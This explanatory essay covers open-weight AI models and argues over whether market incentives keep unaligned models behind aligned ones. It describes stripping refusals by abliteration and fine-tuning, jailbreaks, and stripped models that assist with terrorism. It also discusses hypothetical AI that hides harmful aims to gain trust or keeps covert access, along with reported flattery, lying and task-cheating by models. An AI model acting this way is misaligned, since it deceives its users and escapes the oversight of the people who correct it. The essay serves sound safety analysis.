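# Open-weight AI models and the argument that commercial incentives keep unaligned models behind aligned ones

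## What open weights are, and three meanings of an aligned model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet.

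The most capable models have so far been closed. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models trailed them by four to seven months in mid-2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some people find such a gap reassuring. They argue that customers pay for models that do as they are told, so most of the money and computing power will go to models that behave well, and badly behaved ones will stay behind. How reassuring this is depends partly on what a developer releases when it publishes weights, and partly on what "behave well" means. The usual term in the field is "aligned", which people use in at least three different senses.

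### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the network makes a prediction, typically of the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better.

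The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers do this. The first, pre-training, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed much of what its data contained but has no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions in the same style.

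In post-training, developers shape how the base model responds by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding it for outputs that human raters prefer, and, for mathematics and code, rewarding it for answers that a program verifies as correct. The model learns to refuse certain requests mostly at this stage.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, and people other than the original developer can do it. For example, a clinic with the weights of a general model could fine-tune it on radiological images. Distillation is a variant in which the data consists of a stronger model's outputs, so the weaker model learns to imitate the stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The stronger model can be closed, because distillation needs only its outputs.

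Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the computing has traditionally gone into pre-training, which gives the model its knowledge and skill, and fine-tuning costs much less. Someone who downloads a model therefore gets the results of pre-training for free and can afford to redo the fine-tuning, which helps determine how the model behaves.

### Open weights and open source

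Most open-weight models are not open source, although news reports and companies often call them that. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program, under a licence that lets them do as they like with it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and training data, and few developers publish either.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of seven large industrial democracies, published a non-binding vocabulary to clarify these terms. Its lowest tier, "Weights Available AI", covers models released with their weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" has the same contents under a true open-source licence. Above that, "Open Source AI" adds the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of any data the developer cannot share.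 The top tier requires all the training data. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a commentary by the software analyst firm RedMonk, applied the tiers to 40 leading models that were not closed. Half had restrictive licences and half had open ones, and none met the requirements for either open-source tier. Fully open models exist, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, but RedMonk did not think them competitive with the leading models.

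These distinctions matter a good deal for research and business but very little for misuse, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone who means to break the law, and the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. "Open-weight" can therefore cover every model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer shares.

### What users gain

The UK AI Security Institute lists several benefits of publishing weights. An organisation can host the model privately, so none of its data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own tasks, and it pays only for the computing. A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time, which may break whatever customers have built on it. Researchers benefit too, because some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires direct access to the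 weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add wider effects, including more competition and a better chance for poorer countries to take part. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, so one of its producers has an interest in open weights. Even so, the framework openly acknowledges the drawback that the developer can no longer monitor or control the model.

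### The safeguards that stay behind

Developers protect a model against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, and the main one is training the model to refuse. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks, and the power to ban an account or patch a fault. The distinction follows the one between a model, such as GPT-5, and a product, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access.

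Developers cannot enforce system-level safeguards on people who run an open-weight model themselves. Some developers release a content filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that the filter is still useful against accidents and unsophisticated abuse. The developer also cannot monitor or ban these users. When Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that might help with biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because every request passed through its own servers, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers in the same way, but people can use the model without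 becoming its customers.

Model-level safeguards come with the weights, but the new owner can alter them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make this difficult. It is seldom difficult at present. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no intention of removing safeguards, can weaken a model's refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data seems harder to undo, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove refusals.

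A stripped model is an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has removed. One popular technique, called "abliteration", edits the weights directly. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these uploads will be small or near-duplicates, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what. But with so many available, a person who wants a stripped model rarely needs the skill to make one.

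Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models with "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. No developer has managed to stop them all, but a developer that hosts its own model can notice a jailbreak and block it for everyone at once.

The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which slows the spread and deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again elsewhere.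 A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The safeguards of an open-weight model therefore have to withstand every removal method invented later, because the developer cannot strengthen them in copies people already have.

### Three senses of "aligned"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three concepts that machine-learning papers call alignment: doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and avoiding a takeover by AI. They argue that work on one can set back another. For instance, training a model to make fewer things up improves its reliability, but someone who fears a takeover may think it makes the model a more competent adversary. Disputes about open weights need a slightly different division because so many of them concern whether models refuse requests.

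"Aligned" can mean that a model follows its user's intent. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that tries but does the job badly is still aligned under this definition, and so is one that tries to carry out a person's immoral wishes.

"Aligned" can also mean that a model refuses harmful requests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) puts the rejection rate for such requests at almost zero in the first language models and above 97% in current ones. Developers usually train for obedience and refusal together. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the common approach as training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and notes that this makes a model both better at following instructions and more likely to refuse malicious users. For most users, obedience and refusal rarely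 conflict, which is probably why people use one word for both.

Finally, "aligned" can mean that a model has no harmful aims of its own. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gives his standard example of a misaligned system, one that wants lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. This is the hardest of the three properties to check. Training rewards a model for what it does, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that why the model does it remains largely unknown, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.

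The same response can be aligned in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a thief might ask a model to help break into a company's network and copy its customer records. If the model helps, it follows its user's intent but fails to refuse harm, and if it declines, it does the reverse. Neither response shows whether the model has aims of its own.

Now suppose the same request comes from a security tester whom the company has hired to find vulnerabilities. Helping is harmless, and refusing hinders the tester's work. The model often has only the text to go on, so its success at refusing harmful requests depends partly on guessing who is asking. The developer of a closed model can improve that guess by checking identities and can give vetted testers wider access, but publishing the weights removes this system-level safeguard.

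Or suppose the model does the tester's job well but also keeps a working login to use later, for a purpose nobody gave it. By Christiano's definition it was never aligned with the tester, because it was also trying to do something else. The tester may not notice. If refusing thieves had earned reward in training, the model might refuse every thief and still have that purpose.

So a warning about "unaligned" open-weight models may refer to any of four situations:

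- Someone has stripped the model. It still does what its user wants, and it no longer refuses. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the counterterrorism centre at West Point, reports on two stripped models that complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Stripping can also cost a model some of its ability.

- The model never had the usual safeguards. It may be a bare base model, or its makers may have wanted compliance from the start. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, a model built on a base from the Chinese company ByteDance, is on its makers' description "aligned to you". For the related *Hermes 4 14B* they even devised a test that gives credit for helping where other models refuse. In the sense of following the user's intent, the makers' description is fair. In the sense of refusing harm, it is close to the reverse of the truth.

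- The model obeys a malicious user, with its refusals still in place. The user may hide the purpose, or split the job into steps that each look innocent. Closed models are open to this as well, though there the provider has some chance of noticing.

- The model pursues harmful aims of its own. Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their framework, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. That may be right, but the monitoring that could produce such evidence is one of the things a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

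## The argument that commercial incentives keep unaligned models behind

Models that have lost their refusals, or that have harmful aims of their own, would worry people less if well-behaved models were always more capable and more numerous. There is a commercial argument that they will be. It has five steps:

1. Buyers pay for models that do what they are asked.
2. Money, and the computing power it buys, therefore goes to developers who align their models.
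3. The most capable models are then aligned, and so is most of the AI running at any moment.
4. Unaligned models are older or fewer.
5. Defenders therefore have time to prepare for whatever unaligned models will be able to do, and greater resources when the time comes.

No single writer defends all five steps in this form. The steps combine arguments by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Boaz Barak and Scott Alexander, each of whom attaches conditions that the list omits. The meaning of "aligned" also changes between steps. In step 1, it means that a model follows its user's intent, because that is what buyers pay for. By step 5, it has to mean more than that, because a model that follows a terrorist's intent is no use to defenders.

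### InstructGPT and the value of obedience

The first two steps have some historical support. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model, and users had to word their prompts carefully to get it to do tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, partly by rewarding answers that human raters preferred. The resulting InstructGPT models came in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion weights.

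Human raters then compared the InstructGPT models with GPT-3 on requests like those sent through OpenAI's paid interface. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and still about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The extra training only slightly lowered the models' scores on public tests of language ability. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its paid interface (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

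So a fairly cheap round of fine-tuning did more for the model's appeal than a hundredfold increase in size, and a developer that wanted customers could hardly skip it. The result is also evidence against the worry that there is an "alignment tax", meaning that making a model safer makes it worse.

But the raters mostly rewarded models for following instructions, which a model stripped of its safeguards still does. InstructGPT's commercial success is therefore good evidence that popular models will follow instructions, but much weaker evidence that they will refuse to do harm. It provides almost no evidence about whether a far more capable model would have aims of its own.

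### Aschenbrenner: no deployment without alignment

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (March 2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, thought the "binding constraint" on deploying AGI could well be the ability to align it. He argued that nobody would let a company release even the most powerful model in the world if experts thought it had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He compared this to submitting a drug with that risk to the US drug regulator.

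Aschenbrenner expects some of this pressure to come from buyers, but most of it from newspapers, employees, company boards, politicians and national security officials. He cites the lockdowns of 2020 as proof that a society can go from ignoring a danger to reacting very strongly within weeks. He also makes the more ordinary commercial point that no company could sell a future model across the whole economy without ensuring that it would obey the law. He argues that alignment would be enormously valuable even if it were the main obstacle in only half of all possible futures.

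Aschenbrenner was calling for more work on alignment, and he said the labs were not on track. He claimed that alignment would be profitable, but did not predict that companies would achieve it. His claim also concerns companies that need permission, whereas someone running a model stripped of its safeguards on rented chips has no board to convince and no product to launch. If Aschenbrenner is right, companies will find it hard to sell unaligned models legally, but such models can still exist outside the legal market.

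A footnote to the essay raises the possibility that companies will keep alignment methods secret if those methods become a competitive advantage. Developers of open-weight models might then lack the means to align them, even if they wanted to. In that case, commercial incentives would have made the best closed models safer while leaving open ones less safe than they could have been.

### Barak: relative power

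Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in the last point of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (January 2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. He writes in a personal capacity, though OpenAI sells the kind of obedient closed model that his argument favours.

He compares an unaligned agent to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might well have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. The harm an unaligned agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else, so a single superintelligence bent on destruction would doom humanity, while one among many might not.

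Barak measures intelligence, very roughly, in units of computing power, which people can use to cause harm, to prevent it, or for neutral pursuits such as making money. Order holds now because societies spend much more on police, defence and other protection than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI multiplies what both sides can do with their resources, but Barak expects the present balance to survive as long as defenders keep a dominant share of those resources.

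Barak also gives some reasons to think defenders have a chance. Very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, with killing a thousand people at once taking more effort than killing the same number in many small attacks. Attackers may also not be short of intelligence. Barak thinks better intelligence would have helped the defenders more in cases such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11. And if aligned AIs dominate, they should discover dangerous technologies first, which leaves time to prepare. This last point responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that once technology reaches some level, civilisation will by default be devastated.

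In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (June 2025), Barak addresses why aligned AIs would dominate. The AIs he has in mind follow the intent of their instructions as well as the wording, and report truthfully on what they do and why. They need not love humanity, and they may be fully able to do harm if someone instructs or fine-tunes them to. He expects such AIs to use most of the world's inference computing (the computing used to run models, not train them) for the first years or decades of AGI, "for both commercial and cultural reasons". That sentence is essentially his whole case for steps 1 to 3, and he states it as a belief without further support.

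He then sets two conditions for coping with a world that also contains "bad AIs". The first is that the vast majority of inference computing goes to AIs that are faithful and obedient to *responsible* actors. An obedient model working for a criminal does not count towards that majority, however well aligned it is with its user. The second is that people work to tilt the balance towards defence.

Barak does not think the market will take care of safety either. The first of the *Six Thoughts* is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but its death rate per kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, and there will not be that much time to make AI safe. In the June essay he grants that there are market incentives for safety but argues that they are too weak, because companies want to be first, the worst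 dangers are rare and slow to appear, and the harm from a disaster falls on society at large. He worries less about total failure than about models that are aligned well enough to sell but have faults that people discover only after relying on them.

Even if steps 1 to 3 held completely, the outcome could still be bad. Barak fears that governments could use perfectly obedient AIs for surveillance or repression, since no such AI would leak a secret programme or refuse an order.

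### Alexander: six months' warning

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied this kind of reasoning to open-weight models in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He puts the lead of the best closed models over open ones at about six months and notes that it has held for several years. If the closed models are aligned and an open one is dangerous, he argues, the closed models have about six months to warn people, help them prepare and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects the offence-defence balance to lean in humanity's favour.

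Alexander's argument assumes that the closed models are aligned and does not show that they are. He knows this is a large assumption. "Currently nobody knows how to align AI", he writes, and part of his point is that open weights cannot spoil a situation that the big companies do not have under control anyway.

This argument concerns AIs that turn against people. Alexander finds human misuse more troubling, because anyone can download a model and retrain it to hack, whatever its creator intended. To limit misuse, he relies less on aligned models than on politics. He argues that societies hate preparing for disasters but react fiercely to the first small one. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, and governments to then ban such models. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent (the median death toll in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia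 lists is zero), and he thinks AI will double the effect of an attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold. A minor attack should therefore alarm everyone before a catastrophic one happens.

He raises the best objection himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between a twofold and a thousandfold increase. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. He does not discuss a second problem, which is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but do little about the copies people already had. If the model that caused the minor attack could also support a much worse one, the warning would come too late to contain that model.

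### Buyers reward what they can see

The first step of the argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, as when OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the pressure to please users may have contributed to the flattery. Barak has described the episode as a conflict between a model's training to satisfy its user and its training to follow its developer's rules.

Commercial incentives may do less to correct faults that customers can't see. Aaron Scher, who writes about AI governance, doubts that a company would gain many customers by proving its AI aligned. Scher compares such a proof to labels advertising a company's environmental and social record, which seem to have a small but noticeable effect on what people buy. Hardly any customers appeared to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. The proof would also probably be so technical that fewer than 500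 people could check it.

One weakness in Scher's comparison is that customers benefit personally from an AI that will not steal from them or sabotage their work, but not from a supplier's good environmental record. Not every customer needs to understand the proof, either. Most people can't check the safety case for an aircraft, but they fly because they trust the regulator. A government institute that tested AI models could play the same role.

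That reply works only if misalignment shows up in the product or in the tests. A model with harmful long-term aims would have good reason to behave well in ordinary use, because that is how it would gain access and trust. A customer comparing it with an honest model might see no difference, or might prefer the dishonest one. A reader of Barak's January essay raised this objection with him, and also argued that companies which took alignment seriously would go somewhat slower, so the most powerful AI at any given time would probably be misaligned. Barak answered that alignment is crucial to usefulness, so companies have an economic incentive to spend more on it. He is probably right about everyday faults, and InstructGPT is a good example. It is much harder to see how his answer covers a model that makes itself useful so that it can pursue harmful aims later.

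Barak later replied that current models do not seem to be like that. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he describes their misalignment as "bounded". A model may cheat at a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks obvious rules, but its failures are related to the task. It usually does not pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing something unrelated. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another without fearing that the two will conspire. Barak accepts that scheming could emerge as models improve and that tests for it will get harder, so he calls for monitoring throughout training to catch it early. This is a reasonable case about present models, but it rests on what researchers have observed and has little to do with market incentives.

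Buyers may also tolerate faults they can see. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, one participant in a discussion of these incentives admitted switching to a newer, more capable model that lied blatantly. Many other people also switched. This moved the participant somewhat towards the view that companies will deploy misaligned AIs and that consumers will complain but use them anyway. Companies will no doubt reduce lying that annoys their customers. Still, if people choose a somewhat dishonest model because it is better at their work, money goes to capability first, and step 2 holds only for as much alignment as the work requires.

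Software security went through something similar. According to Barak, many companies for a long time did just enough security work to keep their products from being obviously broken, and it took huge scandals before Microsoft made security its highest priority in 2002. He hopes AI companies will not need similar scandals.

### A stripped copy inherits its parent's ability

Open weights are the biggest problem for step 4. Most unaligned models in circulation are copies of aligned models with the alignment removed, and the people who made them paid for none of the original training. The argument seems to treat unaligned models as the products of rival developers, who neglect alignment, attract fewer customers and fall behind. A developer like that would have to raise the money for its own chips and training.

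A stripped copy is therefore about as capable as the original, apart from any damage the stripping does. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, the best stripped model is about six months behind too, plus the time the stripping takes. The six-month lag exists because the companies with the strongest models have chosen not to publish the weights, not because stripped models lack alignment. If one of those companies published its weights, or a thief stole and posted them, the lag could shrink to almost nothing, and the market's preference for aligned models would not restore it until someone trained a better model.

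A defender of the argument could answer that this choice is also commercial, since a company that has spent heavily on a model would rather sell access than give it away. That is often true, but this incentive is different from the one in step 1, and it can instead favor releasing the model, because some companies find that publishing a capable model helps their business. When they do, commercial demand for aligned models speeds up the unaligned ones by funding the training that the stripped copies inherit.

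The better answer is that aligned models will outnumber unaligned ones, even if they are no more capable. A person with a stripped model has one copy and a few chips, while a large AI company runs enormous numbers of copies at once. That person also cannot easily train a better model. Alexander makes this point when explaining why he fears open weights less than he did in 2016. Back then, he and others imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, allowing anyone who had it to become a leading lab. Now that progress depends on huge amounts of computing, people with the weights can use a model but not improve it.

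The defenders' time advantage in step 5 depends on developers keeping their best weights private, while their resource advantage depends on who controls the chips. A single decision to publish those weights could eliminate the time advantage and leave the resource advantage nearly unchanged.

### What defenders can do with a lead

Six months of warning is useful only if people act on it, and some of Barak's examples suggest that they may be slow to do so. Experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method of verifying data, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it as late as 2020. Hospitals and city halls often cannot afford a full-time security team, so a fix can be available long before they install it. Barak hopes that AI agents will do this tedious work as a sort of permanent security staff, but hospitals and city halls would have to adopt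 the agents first.

Aschenbrenner, Barak and Alexander all cite COVID-19 as evidence that societies can respond quickly, but the example is mixed. Governments imposed extreme measures within weeks, but only once the virus was spreading, and a reader of Barak's January essay pointed out that the world spent far more on countering the pandemic than anyone would need to spend on creating one. By July 2026 Barak had become more cautious. Discussing a possible pause in AI development, he contrasted the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and would not assume that extra time automatically leads to useful adaptation.

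Barak claims that aligned AIs would discover dangerous technologies first. This is most convincing if their owners direct them to search for such technologies, but a company that makes its money from coding assistants may have little reason to do so. He therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

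Even if defenders have far greater resources, whether they have enough depends on the offence-defence balance. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1* explains the idea with an invented country that invades its mountainous neighbour. The balance is the ratio between what the invader spends on the attack and what the neighbour has to spend to stop it. This ratio changes with the terrain, so no single balance applies to all conflicts.

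The same reasoning applies to AI. Let U be the resources of unaligned AIs and A those of aligned ones, and suppose that defenders must spend r units to offset one unit of attack. If the aligned AIs put everything into defence, they hold when

A > r × U, or equivalently A / U > r.

Nobody has measured r, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose aligned AIs have 100 times the resources of unaligned ones. If r is 20, defenders need 20 units for every unit of attack and have 100, five times what they need. If r is 500, they have only a fifth of what they need and lose, despite having 99% of all AI resources. To be safe, they would have to keep the unaligned share of the total below nearly 5% if r is 20, and below about 0.2% if r is 500.

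Even a 100-to-1 advantage in resources may not be enough for the defenders, because most aligned AIs will be busy with other work. Barak's scheme accounts for this with its category of neutral, profit-driven uses. If only a tenth of the aligned resources go to defence, the ratio of defensive to unaligned resources falls from 100 to 10, and the defenders lose if r is 20. They would need to commit more than a fifth. Owners could redirect their AIs once an attack began, if the attack was slow enough.

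In the comments on the January essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pressed Barak on how large r might be. Barak had written that extinguishing humanity completely would be extremely hard, and Greenblatt offered mirror bacteria as a counterexample. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, and natural defences might not work against them. Greenblatt guessed that about 50 experts, given ten years and substantial funding, could build them if nobody intervened, and that a deliberate release would most likely kill the majority of people.

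Barak replied that the ratio between defence and offence cannot be infinite. If 50 experts tried to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 tried to foresee and prevent it, he thought the 5,000 would have "a good shot". He also thought killing 99% of the population might be ten times harder than killing 90%. Greenblatt thought it was more like twice as hard. He also thought that even 5,000 experts might be too few to keep deaths below 30%, partly because the bacteria could kill most large plants as well as people, which staying indoors would not prevent. He considered a ratio well above 100 plausible for some period of technological development.

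The two were arguing about whether r is above or below 100, and both were guessing. Barak said that he was no expert in biology and was not even sure that intelligence was the bottleneck for either side. Another participant doubted that the 50 experts could do it at all. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and University of Utah Health's *Mirror Life Is Still Hypothetical* (2024) says the risk is not imminent because nobody has built anything nearly as complex as a whole bacterial cell. It also warns that scientists know too little to estimate the danger. The example therefore cannot establish that r is 500, but it does show why a ratio of 100 to 1 might not be overwhelming.

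The two men were closer than this suggests. Greenblatt agreed that winning a war against a rogue AI seemed potentially doable, though the chances would depend heavily on which AIs the defenders could use. He also guessed that defence would not be at a substantial disadvantage with the most advanced technology, though it might require measures as extreme as housing everyone in sealed laboratories. He was worried about the period before that technology exists. In the discussion of *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a critic of the June essay similarly said that defence can probably hold if most intelligence is in good hands and people take careful, possibly quite drastic, action, but that they may well not take it.

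Once superintelligent AIs exist, Scher expects about a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal inventions. He objected that aligned AIs would have to find a defence against every one in time, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. Barak took this to assume an infinite ratio. Scher answered that a finite ratio could still be out of reach, just as people in 1825 could not have stopped an approaching asteroid, although stopping one is possible in principle. Barak held that aligned AIs must dominate unaligned ones as completely as the United States dominates North Korea, and that rough parity, like that between American and Russian nuclear forces, would not be enough.

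The formula shows why the number of threats matters. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, each with an r of 20, and a defence against one is useless against the others. If attackers can put all their resources into any one kind, defenders must prepare for all ten, which takes 200 units for every unit of attack. A lead of 100 to 1 is then too small, though it would be more than enough if there were only one kind. Defences that work against several threats, such as better detection of new diseases, reduce the resources needed.

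Defenders must also obey the law. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money, while a defensive AI has to respect property, borders and the limits of its owner's authority. It may not have the right to stop a hostile AI that has broken no law. However, a defensive AI can openly get money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and people have more reason to trust it. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance between offense and defense is uncertain, so several competing AIs could endanger humanity even if researchers had solved alignment.

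The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs a good deal between hacking and biology. In his July 2026 essay, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity because it makes finding and fixing bugs much cheaper, though attackers may benefit first if they adopt it sooner. He is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers there need materials and equipment as well as information, which helps defenders, but a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software patch. He also concedes that open models are improving so steadily that nobody will be able to block dangerous biological advice for ever. Refusals can only "buy time", which he would use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect new viruses early and produce vaccines faster.

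## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

If the commercial argument is right, defenders will have time to prepare, which Alexander puts at about six months. Published estimates of the lag range from zero to almost ten months. They differ partly because the gap has changed over the years, but much of the variation comes from how people measure it.

### How to compute a lag

Take an open-weight model, its score on some measure of ability, and the date D on which its weights came out. Then find T, the first date on which any publicly available closed model had reached that score or a higher one. The lag at release is

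lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to every open-weight model that beat all the open ones before it. In June 2026 the latest was Z.AI's GLM-5.2. It was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a closed model that had come out 3.4 months earlier.

This gap is measured in time. Another measure is the difference in score between the best open and best closed models on a single day. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The nine-point difference does not show how long open models will take to close it, and points on different indexes are not equivalent.

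The two gaps also change differently. The gap in score jumps when a stronger closed model comes out. The gap in time, if it is still measured after an open model's release, grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. If each new open leader is two months behind at release and its successor follows three months later, the lag climbs from two months to five, drops back to two, and averages three and a half. A lag measured only when open models are released will therefore be lower than an average over all days, even if both are correct.

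### Epoch AI's index

Comparing models released years apart requires a consistent scale. A single test, or benchmark, doesn't provide one, because after a year or two the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method.

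The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty d, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 would score 50%, a model at 155 would score 88%, and a model at 165 would score 98%. The first ten points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, so this benchmark distinguishes between strong models much less well than between middling ones.

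A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the whole table of results. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the results overlap enough that an old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models tested on some of each one's benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the otherwise arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

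In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

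Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points (7 to 11). Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

The words "not significantly" shorten the measured lag considerably. Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead of the closed model in at least 5% of those runs. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148, two points below GPT-5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so this rule could easily count the two as level. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average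 lag would have been six months.

The rise in Epoch's estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch used a somewhat different procedure each time, and the range for the earlier estimate includes four months.

### Raschka's series

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, 2026 by Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Like Epoch's index, it uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*). The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over long periods because its component tests change from version to version.

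On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on November 4. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The leading American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, with 323 points. It trailed the best closed models by 175 days when Amazon released it on December 1, about three months more than Kimi did. Anyone can download either model, so the lag that matters for misuse is that of Kimi, the Chinese model.

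Raschka's older cases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026.

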